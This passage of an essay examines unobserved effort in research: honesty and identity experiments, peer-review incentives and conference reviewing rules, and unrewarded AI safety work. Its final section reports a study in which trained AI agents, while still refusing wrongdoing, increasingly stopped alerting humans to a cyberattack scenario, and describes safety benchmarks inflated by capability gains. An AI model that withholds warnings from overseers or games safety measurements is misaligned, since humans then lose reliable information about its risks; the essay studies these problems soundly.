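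Reporting honestly is also easier than doing work that no one sees. Someone who reports a die roll truthfully gives up some money but does nothing difficult, while the biologist who reruns her analysis spends a week on it. Her situation resembles the die experiment only when someone asks her whether she reran it, which most journals never do.

*Pay-what-you-want, identity, and self-signaling in markets* (2012), by Ayelet Gneezy, Uri Gneezy and two colleagues, reports three field experiments on self-image in ordinary purchases, in which some customers could choose their own price. In one, people returning from a boat tour could buy a photograph of themselves. Fewer bought it when they could pay whatever they liked than when it had a low fixed price. Money alone doesn't explain this, since anyone willing to pay the fixed price could have paid the same amount or less. The researchers' explanation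 is that people feel bad about paying less than a fair price, so they would rather go without. The referee who would rather not have received the editor's email is in a similar position.

In another of their experiments, at a pay-what-you-want restaurant in Vienna, diners paid more when they could do so anonymously than when others could see what they paid. This is the opposite of what Andreoni and Petrie found, and it fits the idea that people learn more about themselves from a good deed when they have no audience. But Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay cite an experiment in which Zachary Grossman separated the desire to impress others from the desire to impress oneself, and found stronger evidence for the first.

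### Do reminders of identity change behaviour?

None of the games described so far can show that contributors were acting on an identity. A Wisconsin student who gave all her tokens might have valued being a generous person, but she might also have cared about the other four players or enjoyed giving. To find out whether identity has an effect, an experimenter needs to change it for some people and not others. In several well-known studies, experimenters tried to do this with a few words or a short exercise.

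In a survey before an election, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". They then checked official records to see who had voted. *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (2011) reports that among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 96 per cent in the "voter" group and 82 per cent in the "vote" group. Among 214 people in New Jersey the following year, it was 90 and 79 per cent. These are large effects for a change of wording, since campaigns often struggle to raise turnout by even a few points.

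In 2016, Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and estimated a difference of about zero. A short, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either wording. Bryan and colleagues objected that the new study had used low-profile primary elections, in which being a voter may mean less to people. In 2019, Bryan and two other researchers also argued that the data contained an effect that the replicators' statistical choices had hidden. The wording may still have an effect under the right conditions, but a field that changed "please review carefully" to "please be a careful reviewer" would have little reason to expect much benefit.

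A second approach was to remind people of moral standards just before they had a chance to cheat. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that most people cheat a little, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. They asked 229 students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then to solve number puzzles for a chance to win money. Recalling the commandments seemed to eliminate cheating. Students who could exaggerate their scores claimed an average of 4.2 solved puzzles after recalling books and 2.8 after recalling the commandments, compared with about 3.1 for students who had no opportunity to cheat.

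In 2018, 25 laboratories repeated this experiment using a shared plan they had published in advance. The main analysis covered 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 participants. Among people who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles on average than those who recalled books. This difference was small, opposite to the predicted direction, and could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough that the laboratories should have detected an effect even a fifth the size of the original. The result is strong evidence against the claim that this reminder reduces cheating, but only weak evidence against the broader theory, since people might protect their self-image even if recalling the commandments has no effect on it.

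Professional identity is more relevant to research. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal studied 128 employees of a large international bank. The employees tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, which could earn them up to $200. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work in banking, and the others answered questions about everyday matters such as leisure. The group asked about banking reported winning 58.2 per cent of tosses, compared with 51.6 per cent in the other group. Honest reports would average about 50 per cent. Similar questions about work had no such effect on people in other industries.

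If this result is correct, a professional identity can make people behave worse, which would fit Akerlof and Kranton's account that an identity's effect depends on what the group admires. But this result has not replicated well either. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the study with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region in 2019 and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Banks in different places may have different cultures, so the first bank's employees may have reacted as Cohn and colleagues reported, but their result can't support a general claim about bankers, let alone about professionals.

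Each failed replication tried to change people's sense of who they were within a few minutes, then measured a single decision. Any identity a scientist has as a careful researcher comes from years of training and work, and a sentence in a survey may do little to strengthen or weaken it. The replications therefore give journals and funders a good reason not to rely on slogans. They provide much less evidence about whether a long-held identity affects behaviour, and no comparable experiment has randomly assigned people to work for years in careful or careless laboratories.

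### From students to researchers

There is much stronger evidence that many people contribute or tell the truth unseen than that reminders have any effect. Experiments have found this in different countries, with money and with effort, and in tens of thousands of recorded die rolls and coin tosses. It is also well established that many people give more when others do. But the percentages depend on the details of each game, and some differences between a field of scientists and a group of students would raise them while others would lower them.

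The most obvious difference between these experiments and research is how much people give up. A student in Wisconsin who gave all 20 tokens was 20 cents worse off that round, and a whole round's tokens in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues were worth about 7 pence. By comparison, a careful referee gives up a day. Bergstrom and colleagues found fewer eager volunteers when helping cost a few dollars more, so there might be fewer still for work that takes a weekend. The studies of honesty are more encouraging about stakes, but they also rarely involve sums large enough to matter to a career.

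What counts as contributing is also unusually clear in laboratory games. Players know exactly what each token is worth to the group, and in most games they learn the total within minutes. A referee has to judge for herself whether a fourth hour on the appendix would reveal anything, and she can easily persuade herself that it wouldn't. The games are also short. Giving often falls noticeably within eight or ten rounds, whereas a scientist may referee for forty years.

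Other differences suggest that researchers would contribute more than the students in these games did. Students have no reason to see themselves as good at giving tokens, and nobody has taught them to take pride in it. A mathematician who checks a proof is using skills she spent years acquiring, on a subject she chose, for colleagues who share her opinion of it. Just over half of Andreoni and Petrie's students were taking business degrees, and the students had come to the laboratory to earn some money. If identity-based motives depend on training and long membership of a group, a ninety-minute game among strangers is unlikely to reveal them.

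A field probably contains some people who will do hidden work whatever others do, some who never will, and many conditional cooperators, who will do it while they believe their colleagues do. The finding that half of 44 students in Zurich were conditional cooperators doesn't show that half of all referees are. Experiments with working referees can give a better estimate of each group's size.

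## How well does cooperation hold up in peer review?

Refereeing is a good test of whether researchers contribute when others can't observe their effort. Editors and authors see the report, but hardly anyone can tell how carefully the referee read the paper. Referees also spend hours or days on the work, usually without pay.

An unusual score doesn't show that a reviewer was careless, because reviewers often disagree about the same submission. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that different reviewers gave to the same submission. At the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. At a smaller neuroscience conference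 that reviewed only abstracts, it was 0.16.

Alexander Goldberg and colleagues ran a trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, in which people graded reviews. The graders disagreed with one another about as much as reviewers disagree about papers. The researchers also padded some reviews with uninformative text, and the padded versions received higher ratings.

### How evenly do researchers share the work?

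In *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (2016), Kovanis and colleagues estimated that 20 per cent of researchers did between 69 and 94 per cent of the reviewing in 2015. The range is wide because they modelled several scenarios. They also estimated that biomedicine had more than enough potential reviewers, so the problem was how the field shared the work.

The other 80 per cent were not necessarily free riding. Editors tend to invite people they have heard of, so some researchers, such as postdocs, may never be asked to review. The figures also don't measure how carefully people review. Someone who reviews forty papers a year does far more than her share of the visible work, but she may have to skim most of them.

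### An experiment with deadlines, cash and publicity

Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor tested what makes referees work faster in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014). They randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The comparison group had six weeks to send a report, and a second group had four weeks. A third group had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks and knew that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

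In the comparison group, the median referee took 48 days. The four-week deadline cut this to 36 days, although the journal did not punish anyone for missing it. Cash payments shortened it by about another eight days. After the payments ended, referees who had received them were no slower than those given only the shorter deadline. Public posting saved two or three days.

Tenured professors responded less than untenured researchers to deadlines and cash, but more to public posting. A senior professor may not need $100 or the editor's goodwill, yet still dislike appearing on a public list of slow referees. If so, a field could use social image to influence tenured professors, but only for work that it can report publicly.

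The multitask model predicts that rewarding speed will draw effort away from careful reading. Chetty and colleagues found that none of the treatments had much effect on report quality, but they judged quality by the report's length and whether the editor followed its recommendation. An editor who can't check a derivation may follow a careless recommendation as readily as a careful one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that small incentives speed up reviewing but only weak evidence that they leave care unchanged.

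### Journals that economise on reviewing

The quality of reviewing also depends on the journal, which has to find suitable experts, chase them and read what they send. Kevin Zollman, Julian García and Toby Handfield modelled a journal's incentive to do this work. In their model, each paper has a quality between 0 and 1, which its author knows. The journal sees only an estimate that contains random error, and reducing the error takes effort.

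If publication is worth 1 to an author and rejection lowers her payoff by *c*, she submits her paper when its chance of acceptance is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 20 per cent when *c* is 0.25. Authors with the weakest papers therefore do not submit them.

A journal that wants to publish good papers can review less carefully because fewer bad papers arrive. As *c* rises, reviewing gets worse, and good papers are more likely to be rejected in favor of weaker ones. Average published quality still improves, because so many of the worst papers are never submitted.

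A journal that wants a high rejection rate has an incentive to review less accurately, because this encourages authors to submit weak papers that it can then reject. Suppose accurate reviewing would give a weak paper a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, so its author doesn't submit it. If less accurate reviewing raises the chance to 25 per cent, she submits it, and the journal has a 75 per cent chance of another rejection. In the model, journals that compete on selectivity review less accurately than journals that compete on quality.

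These results depend partly on rejection being equally bad for all authors. If researchers with good papers lose more from the delay that rejection causes, they may not submit them, while the worst papers still arrive. The model also has only one journal, and it treats referees as a source of error that the journal can reduce at will. It helps explain why a journal might not insist on careful reading, but not why a referee would read carefully anyway.

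### Would authors volunteer to submit less?

Authors can also improve reviewing by giving referees fewer papers to read. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, analyse this as a public goods problem. They imagine a conference where authors can enter their papers in a lottery that rejects some of them at random before review. The conference still accepts the same number of papers, but referees have more time for each one.

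If a fraction *w* of the papers remains after the lottery, the error in reviewers' judgements is

*σ* × *w*^*β*,

where *σ* is the error when referees review everything, and *β* is how strongly the error depends on the workload. Each author's utility has three parts:

- the private benefit of publication, which is greater when the conference publishes good papers
- her concern for the average quality of what the conference publishes, whether or not it includes her paper
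- the loss from rejection, which is greater when her own paper is better.

If the lottery rejects 10 per cent of the papers that enter it, an author whose paper has a 1 per cent chance of acceptance gives up a tenth of a percentage point by entering, while an author with a 50 per cent chance gives up five points. Both reduce the referees' work equally. In equilibrium, the papers that enter the lottery are therefore those below some level of quality.

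More authors enter the lottery when they care more about the literature. In a simulation with 50 authors, 37 entered when they gave a tenth of the weight to the private benefit of publication and the rest to concern for the literature. When private benefit had half the weight, 22 entered, and when it had nine-tenths, 7 did. The lottery can still provide most of its benefit when some authors don't care about the literature. In a group of 100 where half the authors had no concern for it and the other half had twice the usual amount, the lottery kept 88 per cent of its benefit.

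This motive is concern for the result, so it weakens as the field grows. The improvement in quality fell by about half when Tang and colleagues increased the number of authors from 100 to 500. Growth would not weaken the motive of an author who entered because she thought responsible researchers ought to, but the model doesn't include such authors.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of *β*. The main simulations set it to 8, so if everybody enters, removing 10 per cent of the papers cuts reviewers' error by 57 per cent. When Tang and colleagues estimated *β* from ICLR's review scores between 2017 and 2025, they found it was about 0.06, which implies a cut of less than 1 per cent. They consider this a lower bound, because ICLR collected more reviews per paper as it grew, which made the average score more reliable. But disagreement between individual reviewers, which extra reviews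 don't reduce, implies a *β* of only about 0.1 if one compares the first year with the last. ICLR also recruited more reviewers as it grew, so neither estimate shows what would happen if the same reviewers had fewer papers.

If reviewing error is as low as estimated for ICLR, a lottery that everyone entered would improve quality only if *β* were about 1 or more, even if the conference accepted just 10 per cent of submissions. If it accepted 20 per cent, a *β* of 20 would not be enough. At a conference with much noisier reviewing and a 10 per cent acceptance rate, a *β* of 0.12 would be enough. The model gives good reason to think that authors who care about the literature would enter a lottery that worked, but there is little evidence that this one would work at ICLR.

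### Compulsory reviewing

Machine-learning conferences have relied on rules instead of volunteers because their rapid growth left little time to wait for people to volunteer. ICLR reviewed about 490 papers for its 2017 conference and received 19,814 submissions for 2026. *Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that submissions rose by 70 per cent and reviews by 62 per cent between 2025 and 2026. The average number of reviews per paper therefore fell from 4.0 to 3.8.

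ICLR's organisers say that AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a research paper. They also found that about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no author among the conference's reviewers. For the 2027 conference, ICLR has the following rules:

- Anyone who is an author of three or more papers must review at least six.
- Every paper must have a qualified author who has registered to review at least three papers. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal.
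- A team without a qualified author is exempt from this duty, but nobody may be an author of more than one such paper.
- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers.
- If an author of three or more papers doesn't finish her reviews, the conference may reject her papers without review, which organisers call desk rejection.

The reviewing duties are similar to those ICLR already had for 2026, while the two limits on submissions are new.

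Xing and Brian applied the 2027 rules to the 2026 submissions to see who would have to do the work. The average paper had 5.7 authors and received 3.8 reviews, so each author was responsible for about 0.67 of a review per paper. The table compares this with the number of reviews a registered reviewer must do.

| Papers she submits | Reviews she is responsible for | Reviews she must do | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
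| 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 6 | 0.4 |

An author who submits twenty papers has the same reviewing duty as one who submits three. About 81 per cent of authors would have no duty, because they submitted only one or two papers and a co-author could register instead. If everyone did only the minimum, the conference would get 84 per cent of the reviews it received in 2026. The other 12,000 or so would have to come from people who did more than the rules required, so even the number of reviews depends partly on goodwill.

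The rules also let a newcomer with several papers escape the one-paper limit by adding a qualified researcher as a co-author. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that this could encourage "gift authorships" for people who contributed nothing, and ask anyone who hears of such an arrangement to report it. Gift authorships would make author lists even less reliable as a record of who did the work.

### Penalties for negligent reviewers

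In 2025, two other conferences began to punish reviewers through their own papers. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes a milder penalty that NeurIPS also adopted. Late reviewers and their co-authors could not see the reviews of their own papers until the late reviews were finished, so they could lose the first five days of the period for replying to criticism. NeurIPS reserved desk rejection for gross negligence that a reviewer failed to correct after a warning.

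The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also warned its 2026 reviewers that it might reject all of their papers if they failed in their duties.

Such penalties also affect co-authors, which gives each team a reason to make sure its members review properly. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* tells authors in computational linguistics to check that everyone on their team submits reviews on time and follows the guidelines. But co-authors are no better than editors at telling how carefully someone read a paper. Some co-authors would also face a considerable risk. Xing and Brian counted 899 submissions whose only qualified author had three or more papers, so one person's failure to finish six reviews could block the papers of co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

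Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, argues that desk rejection is too harsh for anything but the clearest offences. A reviewer who never sends a report is easy to identify, but one who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper also does a lot of harm and has technically done the job. CVPR's 19 rejections might mean that serious negligence is rare, or that organisers can prove only a small part of it.

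AI tools make it easier to write a plausible review without reading the paper. At ICML 2026, a watermark check flagged about 1 per cent of reviews as written by a language model, which a policy prohibited. The conference rejected about 2 per cent of submissions over such violations. Zhong expects the check to catch fewer people as reviewers learn about it.

ICLR has tried to make some of reviewers' hidden work visible. Reviewers must write an initial self-report without AI tools, which organisers can compare with the final review. A large mismatch may lead to penalties. The comparison could expose someone who had a language model write the whole review, but not someone who skimmed the paper and honestly wrote down a few superficial thoughts.

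### Does compulsion produce careless reviews?

Zhong calls compulsory reviewing by every eligible author a "slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only a specialised part of a paper and can't judge a whole one. Others have no time but can't refuse. Both groups have a reason to do just enough to protect their own submissions. Zhong bases this argument on experience and reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

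Requiring people to review could lower the average quality of reviews but still increase the number of careful ones. Suppose 60 volunteers each write one review, and 80 per cent of those reviews are careful. The conference then requires 40 more people to write one each, and only 30 per cent of these are careful. The proportion of careful reviews falls from 80 to 60 per cent, but their number rises from 48 to 60. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 28 extra careless reviews do. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers stay as careful as before, which they might not if they came to see reviewing as a penalty for submitting papers.

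Qualification rules may not help much either. At the neuroscience conference, Zahorodnii and colleagues measured reviewers' reliability by how close their reviews came to the average opinion of each abstract. Among 539 reviewers, reliability was unrelated to how well their own submissions scored. The comparison doesn't show whether people with no publications would review as reliably.

### Points, badges and ratings

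Zhong proposes "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many of these conferences use. A standard review would earn 1 point and an emergency review 2, and a reviewer the conference recognised as outstanding would receive 3 more. Researchers could spend 5 points to skip an assigned duty, 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a borderline paper, or 100 for free registration at a conference. Organisers could also deduct points for minor failings that don't deserve desk rejection.

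This points system would reward people for doing more reviews and allow reluctant reviewers to opt out. It would do less to encourage careful reviewing, because a hasty review that passed as standard would earn the same point as one that took a weekend, and five such reviews would be enough for an exemption. The bonus for outstanding reviews might encourage care, but only if somebody could recognise careful work.

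Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, would ask authors to judge their reviewers. Authors know their own paper better than any editor does, but they may punish reviewers who criticise it. Kim and colleagues therefore divide each review in two:

1. Authors first see the reviewer's summary, the strengths of the paper and any questions. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and how constructive the questions were.
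2. They then see the weaknesses and the score, and can no longer change their rating.

Kim and colleagues propose that authors rate each review before seeing the weaknesses it lists, and that good ratings earn reviewers a digital badge for their online profiles. Authors could use the rating to flag a reviewer who had misunderstood the main idea. But a reviewer who spends extra time on the appendix and finds an error would presumably report it as a weakness, so the rating would not reward that work. Kim and colleagues recognise that reviewers might list many strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. Their evidence that badges work comes from education, where students who could earn them took part more and wrote richer comments.

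A third approach is to judge reviewers by their record. Zahorodnii and colleagues gave more weight to people whose scores on other abstracts had been close to the average. This predicted the average opinion of an abstract with a mean squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.055 when all reviewers were weighted equally. Rewarding reviewers this way could be risky. If three reviewers skim a paper and like it, and the fourth finds a fatal mistake, the fourth is furthest from the average. Reviewers who knew how the system worked might do better by guessing what others would say than by checking the paper.

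### Have the rules improved reviews?

None of these rules and proposals comes with a measurement of its effect on review quality. Koniusz and colleagues describe what they expect NeurIPS's penalties to achieve, and Xing and Brian calculate duties rather than observing how people carry them out. A conference could learn more by excusing a random group of authors from compulsory reviewing and having experts compare the reviews without knowing who had volunteered. The experts would need to check the papers thoroughly themselves, because the length and tone of a review are poor guides to whether it is right.

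Figures on disagreement suggest that reviewing has not collapsed. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent panels judge the same papers. The panels disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers both times, even though the conference had five times as many submissions in 2021. ICLR had compulsory reviewing by 2025, and its reviewers disagreed about as much that year as in 2024, although the number of papers rose by more than half. The reviewing rules may have prevented a decline or made no difference. Agreement is also a poor measure of care, since reviewers who all skim a paper can still agree about it.

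The evidence is much better for the visible part of reviewing. Chetty and colleagues got referees to report faster with a shorter deadline and a modest payment, and when submissions to ICLR rose by 70 per cent, the number of reviews rose nearly as much. Rules can secure a report from a qualified person by a certain date, and penalties can discourage the worst reports. Beyond that, how carefully someone reads depends on whether they care about the result, enjoy the work or want to be a careful reviewer. For example, ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read appendices, which can be any length, so checking a proof there is voluntary.

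## Do researchers do AI safety work that is not rewarded?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good because it protects everyone, including people who did nothing to reduce the risk. Unlike refereeing, much of this work now leads to papers, jobs and pay.

### Paid work and hidden work

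A researcher who finds a new way to interpret a model's internal workings can publish it under her own name, and many people want to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years. MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for powerful AI.

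Other safety work produces little that an employer or funder can reward. Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model will help someone break into a computer network, and the model refuses. She could write up the result, or spend two more days rewording the request to see whether the model still refuses. If it does, her report will look almost the same as it would have without the extra days.

Colleagues can see when a researcher raises doubts, but they may not welcome it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

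A decision not to pursue a risky result is even harder to see. A researcher may think of a training method that would make models more capable but harder to supervise, and decide not to try it. She gives up a paper, and her colleagues never find out. If a rival has the same idea a month later, her decision has delayed the method by only a month.

Better rewards for publishable safety work could even reduce safety work that others cannot observe, as in the multitask model. A safety researcher with a conference deadline has as much reason as any other researcher to skip the two extra days.

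### Stated support and actual effort

About 70 per cent of the AI researchers in a large 2023 survey thought safety research should have a higher priority, according to the news site DailyAI. That year, only 1.5 per cent of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about AI safety. The share rose to 6.1 per cent in 2025, and to 8.3 per cent at ICLR and ICML in 2026. These shares come from nearly 56,000 papers, which a language model classified by title and abstract. By a separate estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research.

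Researchers could have been sincere despite the gap between 70 per cent and 1.5 per cent. If everybody in a field agreed that safety's share of the work should rise from 2 to 10 per cent, nine in ten of them could still work on something else.

Effort grew quickly once money and jobs were available, but researchers also became more worried over the same period. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that in the next round of the survey, from 2024, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent. A year earlier it had been 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading companies.

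Researchers at those companies can be worried too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

Support for a slowdown is also common, though the evidence is thinner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), probably describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. A researcher can hold this view and still work at full speed, because slowing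 down alone would damage her career and hardly change the pace of the field.

Counts of papers and jobs measure only the visible part of safety work. A field could publish twice as many safety papers while its members ran fewer extra tests.

### The tragedy of the AI commons

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model the choice that an individual researcher faces. Governments, companies and professional bodies had published dozens of sets of principles for ethical AI research, which nobody enforced. In the model, each researcher belongs to a group and decides whether to follow a proposed norm. Five parameters determine what happens:

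- *N* is the number of people in the group, such as a laboratory or university department.
- *c* is the share of her resources that a researcher gives up by following the norm.
- *p*\* is the fraction of the group that must follow it for the norm to succeed.
- *r* is how likely researchers think it is that harm will result if the norm fails.
- *m* is the share of their resources that they think they would then lose.

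If enough members follow the norm, nobody in the group suffers the harm, whether or not they helped. If too few do, everyone in the group expects to lose *r* × *m*. As with the dataset that takes 60 days to clean, a researcher's own choice matters only when the group is exactly one person short. On average, she gains by following the norm if

(chance that the group is one short) × *r* × *m* > *c*.

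For example, suppose half the group must follow the norm, half of all researchers currently do, and *r* × *m* is 0.5.

| People in the group | Chance that her choice decides the outcome | Most she could give up and still gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% of her resources |
| 4 | 38% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

Large groups do much worse when the norm is new. If only one researcher in ten follows it, a given researcher's choice decides the outcome 24 per cent of the time in a group of four, but only about one time in 31,000 in a group of 20.

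LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 researchers. The computer repeatedly picks two at random, and the first may copy the second's behaviour. If the second's payoff is 0.1 higher, the first copies her about 62 per cent of the time. Occasionally, a researcher switches behaviour at random. The simulations show how much time the population spends in each state over the long run.

The norm spreads more easily when following it requires less sacrifice, when groups are smaller, and when researchers expect more harm from failure. It usually also helps if fewer people need to take part. But even a small sacrifice can keep the norm from spreading. In some cases a stable mixture of followers and non-followers is possible, yet most of the time almost nobody follows the norm.

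LaCroix and Mohseni draw practical advice from this. People who write norms should make them easy to follow, propose them to individual laboratories or professional organisations before the whole world, and let people choose whether to join. They should introduce norms separately, since few people will accept every part of a long list. They should also estimate the risks accurately, because researchers respond to the risk they perceive. LaCroix and Mohseni add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That seems doubtful for a research field, which would lose its members' trust if they found that the danger had been exaggerated.

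The advice about small groups depends on the model's assumption that a failed norm harms only the group where it fails. Under that assumption, a careful laboratory can protect itself, but an AI catastrophe would affect careful and careless laboratories alike. A group of four would then have little more reason to be careful than a group of 20, because most of the risk would come from other groups.

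Hidden work is also hard to imitate. Researchers in the model copy behaviour they can see, and LaCroix and Mohseni assume that anyone who says she will follow a norm does so. A young researcher can follow a colleague's example by publishing safety papers, but she cannot copy the two extra days of testing that the colleague never mentions.

They also dismiss a proposal to base AI ethics on good character instead of rules, because they see advice to be virtuous as one more principle that nobody enforces. This is a fair objection to the advice, but it leaves out researchers who already want to be careful and so sacrifice less by following the norm.

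### Companies have a different problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse the same kind of dilemma among companies. A company that tests its systems thoroughly spends more and may lose the advantage of being first. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is and partly because failures also harm people who never bought it.

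They identify five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely:

- Companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' cooperation doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Askell and colleagues suggest bringing these about by correcting misconceptions about AI development, sharing research, allowing more oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

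In both analyses, people cooperate more when they give up little by doing so and failure would hurt them a lot. The analyses differ in how much the players can see and do. There are only a few leading AI companies, each can see when another releases a model, and an inspector can ask for test results. One company's delay may also noticeably affect the outcome. In Olson's terms, the companies may form an intermediate group, while their thousands of researchers are closer to a latent one.

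Some people think the companies' problem of coordinating a pause is easier than it looks. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why four of the most powerful executives in AI, who all say it poses a huge risk, couldn't agree to pause if they tried. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could even stop unilaterally.

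Even if the executives reached an agreement, the researchers' problem would remain. An inspector can confirm that a company ran a test before releasing a model, but can't easily tell how hard its staff tried to make the model fail.

### Does danger to oneself remove the dilemma?

Some writers on AI risk argue that this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their view, a researcher who is reckless with AI also endangers herself, so she gains nothing and is making a mistake.

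Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in ten million, and a researcher values her own survival at $10 million. Her private return on that year is one dollar. If she could earn $50,000 more in another job, her own survival would not be reason enough to do the safety work. Even if she has underestimated her effect a thousandfold, the return would be only $1,000.

Suppose that 100,000 people could each do such a year of work, and that their effects add up. Together they would reduce the risk by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to each of them. Each would be $50,000 better off than if nobody did the work, but any one of them could gain another $49,999 by leaving it to the others. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the shared effort is worthwhile to the researchers because they are in danger themselves.

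The claim does hold for people whose own decisions change the risk substantially. Suppose the head of a laboratory would gain $50,000 from an early release that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If he also values his survival at $10 million, the added risk is a loss of $100,000 to him, so the release leaves him $50,000 worse off. But if he thinks it adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, he counts the danger as $1,000 and goes ahead, although learning the true risk would be enough to stop him.

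Better information would not stop someone who understood the risk and expected to gain far more. In the same debate, one reply held that a person who expects enormous benefits from AI might rationally accept even a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Better information can still affect researchers who have no power to make that choice, because it may lead them to support rules that bind everybody.

Concern for other people changes the calculation far more than self-interest does. If all 8 billion people valued survival as highly as the researcher does, her year of safety work would be worth $8 billion in total. She would choose the safety work even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only about 1/160,000 of her own. In the field of 100, she had to value a colleague's gain at almost a fifth of her own.

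This apparent reason for optimism depends on a figure of one in ten million that nobody can check. Her year might have no effect, or a harmful one. Concern for the result can also justify racing. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes companies reasoning that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better if a responsible company builds it first. A researcher who accepts that argument may skip the extra tests because she thinks finishing first is better for humanity.

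### Meeting a target without making systems safer

When papers and jobs depend on measured safety, researchers have a reason to raise the measured score, whether or not the systems become safer. People use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary progress or publicity as progress on safety. Transformer applies it to companies that warn of catastrophe and then present their own safety research as a reason to trust them to build the technology.

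Researchers can overstate progress on safety without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a new model scores 80 per cent on a benchmark of questions about dangerous situations, up from 60 per cent for the previous model, because it understands the questions better. Its developers can report a large improvement in safety, although the new model may be just as likely to comply with an attacker's request and more capable of carrying it out.

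A test can also measure one kind of safe behaviour while another gets worse. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a team of agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). They put the agents through simulated dilemmas at ten points during training. In one, a company wanted its engineers to sign a false safety report, and at least 99 per cent of the agents refused at every point. In another, the agents faced pressure to join a cyberattack, and none did. A benchmark that counted only refusals would have made the model look safe and stable.

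Zarov and colleagues also recorded whether the agents told a human. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent alerted the evaluation team in 77 per cent of runs early in training, but in none by the end. In the false-report scenario, the share of engineers who went to the regulator fell from 68 per cent to below 40 per cent, then recovered to between 53 and 68 per cent.

These declines are public only because Zarov and colleagues looked for them. A team that wanted a good score could have measured only refusals, and readers could not have known which test it left out. Careful safety research therefore depends partly on researchers choosing to run tests that might spoil their results, even when no one can observe the choice.

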